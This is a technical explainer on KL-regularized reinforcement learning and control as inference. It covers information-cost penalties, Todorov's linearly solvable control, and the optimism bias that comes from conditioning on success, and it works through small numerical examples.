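# KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Control as Inference: What Information Penalties Say About a Policy's Goals

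## What does it mean to charge a policy for information?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. KL-regularized reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent departs from a reference behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory, determines the size of the penalty. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that such objectives are now used in recommender systems and in the fine-tuning of large language models. Economics and control theory use similar objectives, with much the same mathematics under other names.

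The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on s and a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return J(π) is the total reward that the policy collects over an episode, on average. (Many papers, *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) among them, also shrink later rewards by a discount factor below 1, which keeps the return finite when the episode never ends.)

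An agent that maximizes only return has no reason to randomize or to stay close to its earlier behavior. An information penalty gives it a reason to do both. Without the penalty, expected reward in a one-step problem is linear in the action probabilities, so putting all the probability on a best action is always optimal.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

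H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or one bit, and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.500 nats.

The KL divergence compares two distributions over the same actions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

The KL divergence of p from q is the log-ratio log(p/q) averaged under p, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. For an 80/20 coin against a fair one, it is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats. This equals the gap between the two coins' entropies, 0.693 − 0.500, because against a uniform reference a lower KL divergence means a higher entropy. The order of the distributions matters, and the fair coin against the 80/20 coin gives 0.223 nats. If p ever uses an action that has zero probability under q, the divergence is infinite.

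Mutual information, I(S;A), measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, writes it as the KL divergence of the policy in each state from the policy's overall mix of actions, averaged over states. If a mouse sees cheese on its left or right with equal chance and moves towards it 80% of the time, the mutual information is 0.193 nats. A mouse that always turns left has zero mutual information because its move doesn't depend on where the cheese is, but its KL divergence from a coin flip is 0.693 nats.

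### The objective and its one-step solution

Write π0 for the reference policy. The agent's problem is to choose π so as to maximize

J(π) − τ · E[ Σ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π0(·|s)) ]

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode. The expected sum is the policy's information cost, in nats, and τ is the price of a nat in units of reward. Its inverse β = 1/τ, the inverse temperature, is the weight of reward against information. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the objective in this same step-by-step form, with η where β stands here. Language-model papers often write β for the price τ, so a "large β" can mean a weak penalty in one paper and a strong one in the next.

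Suppose now that the episode lasts one step, and fix the state. Define a candidate policy by

π_β(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp(β r(s,a)) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ π0(a|s) exp(β r(s,a))

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(s,a) = τ log[π_β(a|s)/π0(a|s)] + τ log Z(s). Put that in place of the reward in the objective. The reference policy cancels, and for every policy π

E_π[r] − τ KL(π‖π0) = τ log Z(s) − τ KL(π‖π_β)

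The first term on the right does not depend on π at all. The other is zero when π equals π_β and negative otherwise. So π_β is the unique best policy, the soft-optimal policy, and its value is

(1/β) log E_π0[exp(β r)]

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same argument to whole trajectories instead of single actions. The identity gives the optimal policy, π_β, and also shows that any other policy falls short of the best attainable score by exactly τ times its KL divergence from π_β. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this to justify comparing training methods by their penalized return.

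The solution multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(βr), then rescales the results to sum to one. This is called an exponential tilt. Actions with equal reward keep their relative odds from the reference, and an action that the reference excludes stays excluded whatever its reward. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the policy. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. With more than one step, the expected soft value of the next state is added to the reward in the exponent, which makes the formula recursive.

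### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that sees whether cheese is on its left or right, then moves left or right. The two locations are equally likely. The mouse gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. Let the reference policy choose a direction by flipping a fair coin.

At β = log 2, the two exponentials are 2 and 1/2. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1 and 0.25, so Z = 1.25 and the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 1/1.25 = 0.8. Its expected return is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.193 nats, the same as for the 80/20 coin. With τ = 1/0.693 = 1.443 per nat, the penalty is 0.278. Subtracting it from the return leaves 0.322, which matches the formula (1/β) log 1.25.

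With a penalty weight of 1.443, a mouse that always finds the cheese earns a reward of 1 but incurs an information penalty of 1.443 × 0.693 = 1, so its net return is zero. A mouse that chooses by coin flip also nets zero, because it incurs no penalty and earns no reward on average.

| β | Chance of cheese | Return | Information cost (nats) | Return minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
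| ½ log 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.057 | 0.170 |
| log 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.193 | 0.322 |
| 2 log 2 | 0.941 | 0.882 | 0.469 | 0.544 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 1 |

As β goes to zero, the information penalty dominates, the policy falls back to π0, and the value is the average reward under π0. As β goes to infinity, the penalty's weight vanishes, the policy picks the best action, and the value is the maximum reward. The policy's KL divergence from π0 stays finite, and with two actions and a uniform π0 it cannot exceed log 2. Each further increase in return requires more information than the last. The first 0.6 of return takes 0.193 nats, and the last 0.4 takes another 0.5.

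### Ortega and Braun's bounded rationality

One reason to penalize a policy for departing from a reference, proposed by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, is that choosing well takes effort. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) gives the example of a saver who loses money for as long as they keep comparing investments. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) uses an antelope that would probably be eaten by a predator before it had considered every escape path. In both cases, classical decision theory prescribes the option with the highest expected utility and leaves out the cost of finding it. A bounded-rational agent trades utility against that cost. It starts with a default behaviour π0, deliberates, and ends with a behaviour π, and the cost attaches to the change from π0 to π.

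The 2012 paper derives the KL divergence from axioms about the cost of deliberation. Suppose deliberation narrows the possibilities down to an event that had probability p beforehand. The axioms require the cost to be a real number that depends only on p, adds up across successive stages of narrowing, and is higher for less probable events. Since the probabilities of successive stages multiply while their costs add, the cost must be logarithmic, −(1/β) log p, where β is a free parameter. The average extra cost of acting from π, when the agent would otherwise have acted from π0, is then (1/β) KL(π‖π0). Ortega and Braun call utility minus this cost a (negative) free energy difference. The name comes from physics, where squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p. I would not rely on this analogy. *Choice at Finite Capacity*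 (2026), an economic treatment of the same objective, does not rely on it either, and adopts the form of the optimization without a literal temperature.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) replaces the gas with a search. The agent draws a candidate action from π0, accepts it with probability exp(β(r − r_max)), where r_max is the highest available reward, and draws again if it rejects. Accepted actions follow the soft-optimal policy exactly. At β = log 2, the mouse accepts every correct move and a quarter of the wrong ones. It accepts 62.5% of its draws, so it needs 1.6 draws on average, and four in five accepted moves are correct. At β = 0 it always takes the first draw, and as β grows without limit the average approaches two draws. The number of options hardly matters, because splitting each move into a thousand equally good variants doesn't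 change the acceptance rate.

The search also shows that the KL charge tracks effort only loosely. The logarithm of 1.6 draws is 0.470 nats, but the mouse's KL charge is only 0.193 nats. Ortega and colleagues derive a decomposition that attributes the other 0.277 nats to the difficulty of accepting moves. The mouse makes a wrong move a fifth of the time, and each wrong move adds log 4 = 1.386 nats because the search accepts it with probability 1/4. The KL charge and the logarithm of the expected number of draws are equal when β is zero or infinite and differ in between.

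An old objection to theories of this kind is that weighing the effort of thinking against its benefit takes more thinking, whose effort must also be weighed, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues accept this objection. Their agent never solves the trade-off. It searches until its resources run out, and to an outside observer its choices look like the solution. On this account, the penalized objective describes the agent's behaviour from outside, and the agent need not represent that objective.

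The axioms assume a lot, starting with the claim that cost depends on probability alone. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, give a counterexample: finding an item by checking a list entry by entry takes far longer than repeatedly halving a sorted list, though both end in the same certainty. Additivity restricts the cost even more. Gottwald and Braun prove that it singles out the KL divergence, up to a constant factor, and that many other divergences are acceptable costs without it. For example, choosing one of eight equally likely options has a KL cost of log 8, whether the choice is made in one step or in three successive halvings at log 2 each. Under Pearson's χ² divergence, the same choice costs 7 in one step but a total of 3 in halvings. Gottwald and Braun suggest reading the KL divergence as a lower bound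 on the cost, which remains however cleverly the decision is ordered.

Ortega has since loosened the assumption. His 2026 paper allows a family of divergences and, in simulations, infers which one governs an agent's choices from the choices themselves. It does not single out a value of β. Ortega and colleagues say that the exact relation between the information penalty and the time or memory an algorithm uses is unknown.

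### Three readings of the charge

The information penalty can therefore be read as a penalty on computation, with β representing the agent's capacity. This reading is much more idealized than the antelope example suggests.

Many people who train agents have no such interpretation in mind and add the penalty because it helps learning. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) tested an entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty towards uniform choice, in a small gridworld where the algorithm had access to the exact gradient. The bonus led to better solutions even without sampling noise, apparently because more random policies smooth the objective that the algorithm maximizes. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, mention that the penalty is also used to encourage exploration and to restrain overly deterministic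 policies that bias the agent's estimates of reward.

Ji and colleagues quantify the benefit. Their learner chooses among K actions with unknown rewards for T rounds, and its regret is its total shortfall from the best *penalized* score. Under a weak penalty, the worst-case regret grows roughly as √(KT). When the penalty is strong enough that β is below √(T/K), regret grows no faster than about βK log²T. With ten actions and 100,000 rounds, that threshold is β = 100. Part of the speed-up comes from the penalized score being an easier target, and Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on that score may do worse than the optimum on plain reward.

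One can also read the reference policy π0 as a belief. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the exponential tilt as a generalized form of Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior and exp(βr) in place of the likelihood. The rule is generalized because exp(βr) need not be the probability of any data. In the mouse example, the prior odds between left and right are even and the reward favours the cheese side by exp(2β) = 4 to 1, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1, which again gives a probability of 0.8. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) also takes this approach, deriving the multi-step objective by conditioning a prior policy on the event that the trajectory is optimal. On this reading, the infinite penalty for an action that π0 excludes corresponds to the fact that no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero.

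All three readings give the same policy, so we can't tell them apart from the policy alone. They differ on whether a nat of information penalty is evidence of effort, a setting someone chose for training, or the distance between a prior and a posterior.

Goals enter this calculation only through the reward. In the table, the mouse's information penalty rises with its success at reaching the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues give the 80% mouse a goal-directedness of 0.19 nats, on a measure of how much better than chance the pursuit of cheese predicts its moves. But the mouse that always turns left makes it hard to infer a policy's goal from its penalty, because it departs from the coin flip by 0.693 nats, exactly as far as the mouse that never misses, and finds the cheese only half the time. Does the information penalty measure how much of a trained policy's behaviour serves a goal, or only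 how far the policy has moved from the reference?

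## When does an information cost make optimal control a linear problem?

Planning several steps ahead is hard because the best move now depends on how well the agent will move later. The value function v(x) is the expected total cost from state x onward under optimal behavior. The Bellman equation sets v(x) equal to the immediate cost plus the expected v of the next state, minimized over the agent's choices. That minimum makes the equation nonlinear, and standard algorithms such as policy iteration have to alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it. Todorov showed in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) that a KL penalty on the agent's state transitions removes the minimum and leaves a set of linear equations.

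### Paying to change where the system goes

In Todorov's problems the agent doesn't choose between actions such as "left" and "right". It chooses the probabilities u(x'|x) of the next state directly. The system also has passive dynamics p(x'|x), the probabilities with which it moves when the agent does nothing. Each step costs

q(x) + KL(u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x))

where q(x) is the cost of being in state x. Without the KL term, as Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, the agent would simply jump to the cheapest state. With it, any transition that is impossible under p has an infinite cost. The passive dynamics take the place of the reference policy π0, and costs replace rewards. Todorov fixes the price of a nat at 1, so q corresponds to −βr, and cheaper information means a larger q.

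The Bellman equation for this problem is

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of Σ u(x'|x) [log(u(x'|x)/p(x'|x)) + v(x')]

Todorov now changes variables to z(x) = exp(−v(x)), the desirability of a state, which is high where the remaining cost is low. The bracket becomes log[u(x'|x) / (p(x'|x) z(x'))]. The products p(x'|x) z(x') don't sum to one, so divide them by their sum, G(x) = Σ p(x'|x) z(x'), and define

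u\*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / G(x)

The quantity to minimize is then KL(u‖u\*) − log G(x), so u\* is optimal for the same reason as in the one-step problem. It is the exponential tilt of p, with −v(x') as the reward. What remains is v(x) = q(x) − log G(x), or, after exponentiating,

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z(x')

The equation is linear because the unknown desirabilities appear only in a weighted sum whose weights come from q and p. At a goal state, z is exp(−final cost), which equals 1 if the final cost is zero.

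### A three-state chain

Take three states in a row, with state 3 as the goal. From state 2 the system drifts to state 1 or state 3 with probability 1/2 each. From state 1 it stays put or moves to state 2, again with probability 1/2 each. Every step outside the goal costs log 2, so exp(−q) = 1/2, and the linear equations are

z₂ = ½(½z₁ + ½·1) and z₁ = ½(½z₁ + ½z₂)

The equation for z₁ gives z₁ = z₂/3. Substituting that into the equation for z₂ gives z₂ = 3/11 and z₁ = 1/11.

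From state 2, the products p·z are 1/22 for state 1 and 11/22 for state 3, so the optimally controlled chain moves to the goal with probability 11/12. From state 1, it moves to state 2 with probability 3/4.

Adding up the costs from state 2 confirms the answer without the exponential trick. The state cost is 0.693. The KL divergence of an 11/12–1/12 split from an even one is 0.406. With probability 1/12 the system falls back to state 1, where the remaining cost is log 11 = 2.398, which adds 2.398/12 = 0.200. The total is 1.299, which equals −log(3/11).

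The next table compares this controller with two simpler ones, starting from state 2.

| Behaviour | Average steps to goal | State cost | Information cost (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 2.773 | 0 | 2.773 |
| Optimal | 1.21 | 0.840 | 0.459 | 1.299 |
| Always move to the goal | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |

The optimal controller leaves a one-in-twelve chance of slipping back because removing that chance would take another 0.287 nats and reduce future cost by only 0.200.

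Todorov also interprets the KL term as a payment scheme. Before each transition, the controller agrees to pay log(u/p) for each possible next state, and it then pays the amount for the state that occurs. In state 2, the amount is 0.606 for a move to the goal and −1.792 for a move back, so the controller receives money if the system moves back. Its expected payment is 0.406, which is the KL divergence.

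### What linearity buys

The most direct benefit of a linear equation is speed, because the agent solves it only once. Todorov, in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009), equates this work to half a step of policy iteration. The agent can also start with z = 1 in every state and apply the equation repeatedly. In the three-state chain, each pass eventually reduces the error to about 40% of its previous size. When the task never ends and the agent minimizes its average cost per step, the desirabilities form the principal eigenvector of a matrix built from q and p, and the average cost is minus the logarithm of the corresponding eigenvalue.

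Todorov tested the method on shortest paths, using a map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes. Each step from a node other than the destination had a cost of 40, which made the KL costs small by comparison. Dividing v by 40 and rounding down gave every shortest-path length correctly, and the method was about five times faster than dynamic programming. Todorov did not thoroughly compare it with algorithms designed for shortest paths.

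Discounting makes the equation for z nonlinear, because z then appears raised to the power of the discount factor γ. The agent still has a formula for its best move given z. Nakhleh, Eksin and Ekin show in *Simulation-Based Optimistic Policy Iteration for Multi-Agent MDPs with Kullback-Leibler Control Cost* (2024) that the optimal transition probabilities are proportional to p(x'|x) z(x')^γ.

#### Sampling and path integrals

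Substituting the linear equation into itself over and over gives

z(x) = E_p[exp(−total state cost along the path)]

where the average runs over paths of the *passive* system. In the chain, half of the passive paths from state 2 go straight to the goal. Their weight is 1/2, so they contribute 1/4. An eighth of the paths take three steps, and they contribute 1/64. The longer paths add about 0.007, which brings the sum to 3/11. So an agent can estimate its optimal cost by watching the system drift, without trying out any controller. The estimate is poor when drifting paths rarely reach the goal, since a few lucky paths then dominate the average.

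Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, apply the KL divergence to whole paths from the start. The optimal distribution over paths is the passive one multiplied by exp(−total state cost) and rescaled. In the chain, the direct path from state 2 has a share of (1/4)/(3/11) = 11/12, which is the probability found above. The Bayesian reading of the tilt therefore carries over to paths, and it lets Kappen and colleagues use standard inference algorithms for control. (Models that condition on a "success" variable put the same idea to more general use.)

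Their formulation contains an older method, path integral control, as a special case. There the state moves continuously, random noise of size σ pushes it about, and the agent adds a push u of its own through the same channels. Over a short time h, the push shifts a bell curve of variance hσ² by hu. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal variance is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, which here comes to

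(hu)² / (2hσ²) = h u² / (2σ²)

Engineers have long used a cost proportional to u² to measure control energy. In this setting, the information cost and the energy cost are the same quantity.

#### Adding solutions together

The sum of two solutions to a linear equation is also a solution. Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009) uses this to combine controllers for old tasks into controllers for new ones. The tasks must share their passive dynamics, running costs and end states, and may differ only in their final costs f_k. If the new final cost f satisfies exp(−f) = Σ w_k exp(−f_k), then z = Σ w_k z_k in every state. The new controller is a mixture of the old ones with weights proportional to w_k z_k(x), so each old controller gets more weight in states from which its own task is easy.

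Suppose a single state has an exit on each side, the system drifts to either with probability 1/2, and the step has a cost of log 2. An agent that must leave by the left exit has desirability z = 1/4, because it incurs log 2 for the step and another log 2 for ruling out the right exit. An agent that must leave by the right exit has the same z. Adding the two gives z = 1/2, the desirability when either exit is acceptable. Accepting more outcomes lowers the information cost, in this case to zero, because drifting already achieves the goal. The only remaining cost is the log 2 for the step.

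Todorov applied the method to a human arm model with about 20 million states. Solving for one target took under two minutes. A mixture of two controllers moved the hand to one of two targets, depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets if something knocked the hand off course. Todorov calls these results preliminary.

Dvijotham and Todorov show that the equation also stays linear with the Rényi divergences, a one-parameter family that includes the KL divergence, provided that the agent's attitude to risk changes with the parameter. In their simulation of a point mass on two hills, the risk-averse controller stayed on the lower, broader hill, while the risk-seeking controller preferred the taller, steeper one.

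### Towers of blocks and stag hunts

Large problems have too many states for even a linear equation to be practical. Kappen and colleagues tested approximate inference as an alternative, starting with a block-stacking puzzle. Blocks stand in stacks around a ring, and under the passive dynamics the top block of a randomly chosen stack moves left, moves right or stays where it is. In the smallest example, a tower of four blocks had to be moved from position 1 to position 3 on a ring of four positions. The exact solution gave equal probability to moving the first block left or right, since both are equally good. The most likely plan spread the blocks out until each position held one, then rebuilt the tower.

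Exact inference soon became impractical. Four blocks on six positions took about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, a fast approximate method, often failed on the larger rings. The cluster variation method, which is slower, found a correct plan in every run. Kappen and colleagues also gave it 40 blocks on eight positions with no target arrangement, only a penalty for the blocks being spread out. It took about an hour of computation per time step and produced a plausible plan, though they had no exact solution to compare it with.

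Their other example adapts the stag hunt, a game in which a hunter can catch a hare alone but needs a partner to catch a stag. Two hunters wander at random on a 5 × 5 grid with a hare in each corner and a stag in the middle. After four steps, a hare is worth 2 and a stag 10. Kappen and colleagues divide these rewards by a parameter λ, which is the same as τ, the weight on the information cost. At λ = 10 the most likely paths led each hunter to a hare, and at λ = 0.1 they led both hunters to the stag. Ten hunters on a grid of 400 cells behaved similarly, except that hunters too far from any stag still went for hares. The switch from hares to stags was sharper in larger groups and happened near λ = 1.

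Kappen and colleagues offer this as an explanation of how cooperation emerges. I think that goes too far, because the risk in a stag hunt comes from not knowing what the other hunter will do, and here one calculation plans for both. λ also affects how far the hunters depart from their random walks, not just whether they hunt hares or stags. At λ = 10 a stag is worth only one nat, so the optimal hunters can depart from their random walks by at most one nat in total. They mostly wander, which is easy to miss in a plot of the most likely step at each turn. The rewards are the same at both values of λ, so hunters who ignore the stag may value it just as much as hunters who chase it.

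### The price of linearity

The derivation assumed that the agent can choose any next-state distribution that avoids impossible transitions. Real agents usually have less control. A boat's engine may push it only forward and back, while the wind also blows it sideways. The derivation requires that noise and control be able to cause the same transitions, which Todorov regards as the more significant limitation.

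Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, show that in discrete time, being able to push in the same direction as the noise is not enough to reach the optimal distribution u\*. An agent that chooses its push before the noise arrives can move the centre of the next-state distribution but can't make it narrower. To reach u\*, it would have to know the noise in advance. Path integral control avoids this problem because its time steps are infinitely short. Over a very short step, z is nearly an exponential function of the next state, and multiplying a bell curve by an exponential shifts it without changing its width.

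The control cost, h u²/(2σ²), also depends on the noise, so halving σ quadruples the cost of the same control u. A designer who wants both low noise and a low control cost therefore can't set the two separately. Raising q partly compensates, until exp(−q) becomes too small for the computer to represent.

### Charging transitions and charging actions

Most KL-regularized reinforcement learning penalizes the agent's choice of actions, using KL(π‖π0), whereas Todorov's formulation applies the penalty to the distribution over next states. Whether the two penalties agree depends on how random the outcome of each action is.

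Suppose the dynamics are deterministic. If each action leads to a different state, choosing an action is the same as choosing the next state, so the penalty on actions equals the penalty on transitions. The optimal policy is π0(a|x) z(x') rescaled to sum to one, where x' is the state that action a leads to. If several actions lead to the same state, only the penalty on actions depends on how the agent divides its probability among them. That penalty is lowest when the agent keeps their relative odds from π0, and the two penalties are then equal.

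Ito and Kashima use this to recover the linear equation. They drive the reference in a deterministic system with random inputs, so that the agent can produce every transition that the reference can. Their simulated agent balanced a pole on a moving cart by choosing among 21 forces, estimating each desirability from 5,000 sampled paths. The reference in this version is an agent that acts at random rather than one that does nothing.

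When the dynamics are random, the charge on actions and the charge on transitions can differ. Suppose the agent in state 2 of the chain chooses left or right, its reference policy is a coin flip, and the dynamics reverse its choice a quarter of the time. An agent that always chooses right incurs an action charge of 0.693 nats. It reaches the goal with probability 3/4, so its transition charge, the KL divergence from an even split, is only 0.131 nats. The transition charge can never exceed the action charge, because an observer who sees only the results has less evidence of a departure from the reference than one who also sees the choices. The agent can no longer achieve the optimal probability of 11/12. If it solves the linear equation anyway, it underestimates its costs, because the equation assumes that it can also change the odds of a reversal by incurring a larger charge.

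Todorov also approximates ordinary problems with a fixed list of actions. His method solves for a state cost q and passive dynamics p that give each original action its original cost. It then finds the linear solution and replaces each optimal transition with the nearest available action. On a machine-repair problem, the resulting policy was 0.9% worse than the optimum, while a random policy was 64% worse. The method has no guaranteed error bound. It also changes the meaning of p, which is now chosen to reproduce the original costs.

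### Doing nothing as a reference

Where p does describe an undisturbed system, it has a physical meaning that an arbitrary default policy lacks, and the information cost measures how strongly the agent interferes. Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2014), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost*, give the example of a neural prosthesis, whose passive dynamics are its movements when the user isn't controlling it. Large departures from those movements typically use energy. In their other example, a tracker follows moving targets around a network, and p can be the tracker's prior guess about how the targets move. A random walk on a graph, the usual choice of p in discrete problems, is often just a convention.

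An agent can succeed without interfering. In the three-state chain, an agent that does nothing still reaches the goal in four steps on average, with no information cost.

When p is known and the agent is optimal, however, an observer can infer its costs from its transitions. Todorov shows that finding these costs is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck at a wrong answer. In the chain, the agent moves from state 2 to states 3 and 1 in a ratio of 11 to 1. The passive odds are even, so z₃/z₁ = 11. Moves from state 1 give z₂/z₁ = 3 in the same way. With z₃ = 1 at the goal, the linear equation then gives a cost of log 2 for each step.

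The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. In a chain this small, any behaviour that uses all four moves is optimal for some q, though the costs may be negative. The result also depends on p. An observer who mistook the controlled chain for the passive one would find no information cost and conclude that the agent had no preference among the states.

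## Why does inferring actions from success give the same policy?

Control as inference assumes that everything went well and computes which actions the agent probably took, whereas a planner usually starts from an action and predicts how well it will turn out. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that a method for estimating the state of a system could also solve certain control problems. Todorov's linear problems are a special case in which choosing an action means choosing the next state. Levine treats actions and next states separately, which makes the method more general but causes problems when the environment is random.

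### Treating success as an observation

Let ξ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode of T steps. Before any evidence comes in, the agent acts from the reference policy and the environment responds, so the prior probability of a trajectory is

p0(ξ) = p(s₁) Π π0(a_t|s_t) p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

Levine then adds a binary optimality variable O_t for each step. It equals 1, meaning that the step was a success, with probability

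p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(β r(s_t,a_t))

Nothing in the world produces O_t. It is a device for getting rewards into a probability model. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the rewards must be zero or negative, but in an episode of fixed length one can subtract the largest reward from all of them without changing the policy. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a trajectory, given success at every step, is

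p(ξ | O = 1) ∝ p0(ξ) exp(β Σ r(s_t,a_t))

For the mouse and the cheese, subtracting 1 turns the rewards into 0 and −2. At β = log 2, a correct move always succeeds and a wrong one succeeds with probability 1/4. Given success, the mouse moved towards the cheese with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8, as before. Ortega, Braun and colleagues describe a search in which the agent draws actions and rejects some of them. It accepts correct and wrong moves with these same two probabilities, so the actions it keeps are samples from this posterior.

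### Messages that become values

With many steps there are too many trajectories to list, so the calculation runs backwards from the last step. Let m(s,a) be the probability of success at every remaining step if the agent takes action a in state s and acts from π0 afterwards. Let m(s) be the same probability before the agent has chosen an action. Then

m(s,a) = exp(β r(s,a)) Σ p(s'|s,a) m(s') and m(s) = Σ π0(a|s) m(s,a)

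with m = 1 after the last step. The literature calls these quantities backward messages. Bayes' rule turns them into a policy:

π(a|s) = π0(a|s) m(s,a) / m(s)

Earlier successes drop out, since they have no bearing on the current action once the current state is known.

The link to reward appears on taking logarithms. Define Q(s,a) = τ log m(s,a) and V(s) = τ log m(s). The second message equation becomes

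V(s) = τ log Σ π0(a|s) exp(β Q(s,a))

If the dynamics are deterministic, each action leads to a single state s', and the first equation becomes Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'). The equations are then those for the soft-optimal policy, and V is the soft value. So inferring actions from success and maximizing penalized return give exactly the same policy in a deterministic environment.

Todorov's desirability is a message of this kind. It is the probability that an uncontrolled system succeeds at every remaining step, when each step succeeds with probability exp(−q).

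### Conditioning on luck

When an action can lead to several states, the message equation gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + τ log Σ p(s'|s,a) exp(β V(s'))

The soft-optimal policy uses the plain average of V(s') here. Inferring actions from success uses the exponential average, which gives more weight to the best outcomes, so a single very good one can dominate it. The two differ because success is evidence about both the agent's actions and chance.

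Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with reward −1 and a risky action whose reward is 0 or −4 with equal probability. Let β = 1, and let the reference policy choose each action with probability 1/2. The safe action succeeds with probability e⁻¹ = 0.368, and the risky one with probability (1 + e⁻⁴)/2 = 0.509. Given success, the probability that the agent took the risky action is 0.509/(0.509 + 0.368) = 0.58. But the risky action's average reward is −2, so an agent that cares about average reward should favor the safe action. If we hold the odds of the gamble fixed, the safe action has weight e⁻¹ and the risky one e⁻², and the probability of the risky action falls to 0.27.

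| | Coin flip | Exact conditioning | Dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of risky action | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Average reward | −1.5 | −1.58 | −1.27 |
| Information cost (nats) | 0 | 0.013 | 0.111 |
| Reward minus charge | −1.5 | −1.59 | −1.38 |
| Chance of "success" | 0.439 | 0.450 | 0.406 |

Exact conditioning earns less than the coin flip and also incurs an information penalty. The posterior changes the odds of the gamble too, with the good outcome occurring in 98% of successful episodes that include the risky action. Levine compares this to an agent that believes it can influence the dynamics, subject to a penalty for departing from the true ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting optimism an artifact of exact inference, and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) likewise describes a posterior biased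 towards trajectories that reach the goal by chance.

The new policy does raise the chance of success, as the last row of the table shows. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies methods that collect episodes, keep the successful ones and imitate the actions in them. Successful episodes contain lucky draws that imitation can't recreate, but Russo proves that exact imitation never lowers the chance of success. In a one-step problem, the relative improvement equals the χ² divergence of the new policy from the old. For the gamble, both are 0.026. But the average reward falls, because success here is measured by exp(βr), not r.

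Russo's example shows how little the method can improve a policy. Suppose two slot machines pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A gambler who first picks between them by coin flip, then imitates the plays that paid out, will play the better machine 50.5% of the time, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy.

The bias grows if the agent adopts each posterior as its next reference policy and conditions on success again. In the gamble, each round multiplies the odds of the risky action by 1.38, so after ten rounds its probability is 96%. *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2012) proves that this iteration converges to the policy with the highest average of exp(β × total reward), a risk-seeking objective. The bias is smaller when β is smaller, and in the gamble exact conditioning favours the risky action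 only when β is above about 0.61.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy is to let the agent change its policy and nothing else. Write q_π(ξ) for the probability of a trajectory when the agent follows π in the real environment. It has the same form as p0(ξ), with π in place of π0. The KL divergence of q_π from the posterior is

KL(q_π ‖ p(ξ|O=1)) = E_π[log(q_π(ξ)/p0(ξ)) − β Σ r] + log p(O=1)

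Inside the logarithm, the starting-state and dynamics terms cancel. Only the ratios π/π0 are left, and their expected log-sum is the information cost. Rearranging gives

log p(O=1) = β J(π) − information cost + KL(q_π ‖ p(ξ|O=1))

The last term can't be negative, so the other two are a lower bound on log p(O=1), called the variational bound. Dividing the bound by β gives J(π) − τ × information cost, which is the KL-regularized objective. Since log p(O=1) doesn't depend on π, the policy that maximizes this objective is also the one whose trajectories are closest to the successful ones.

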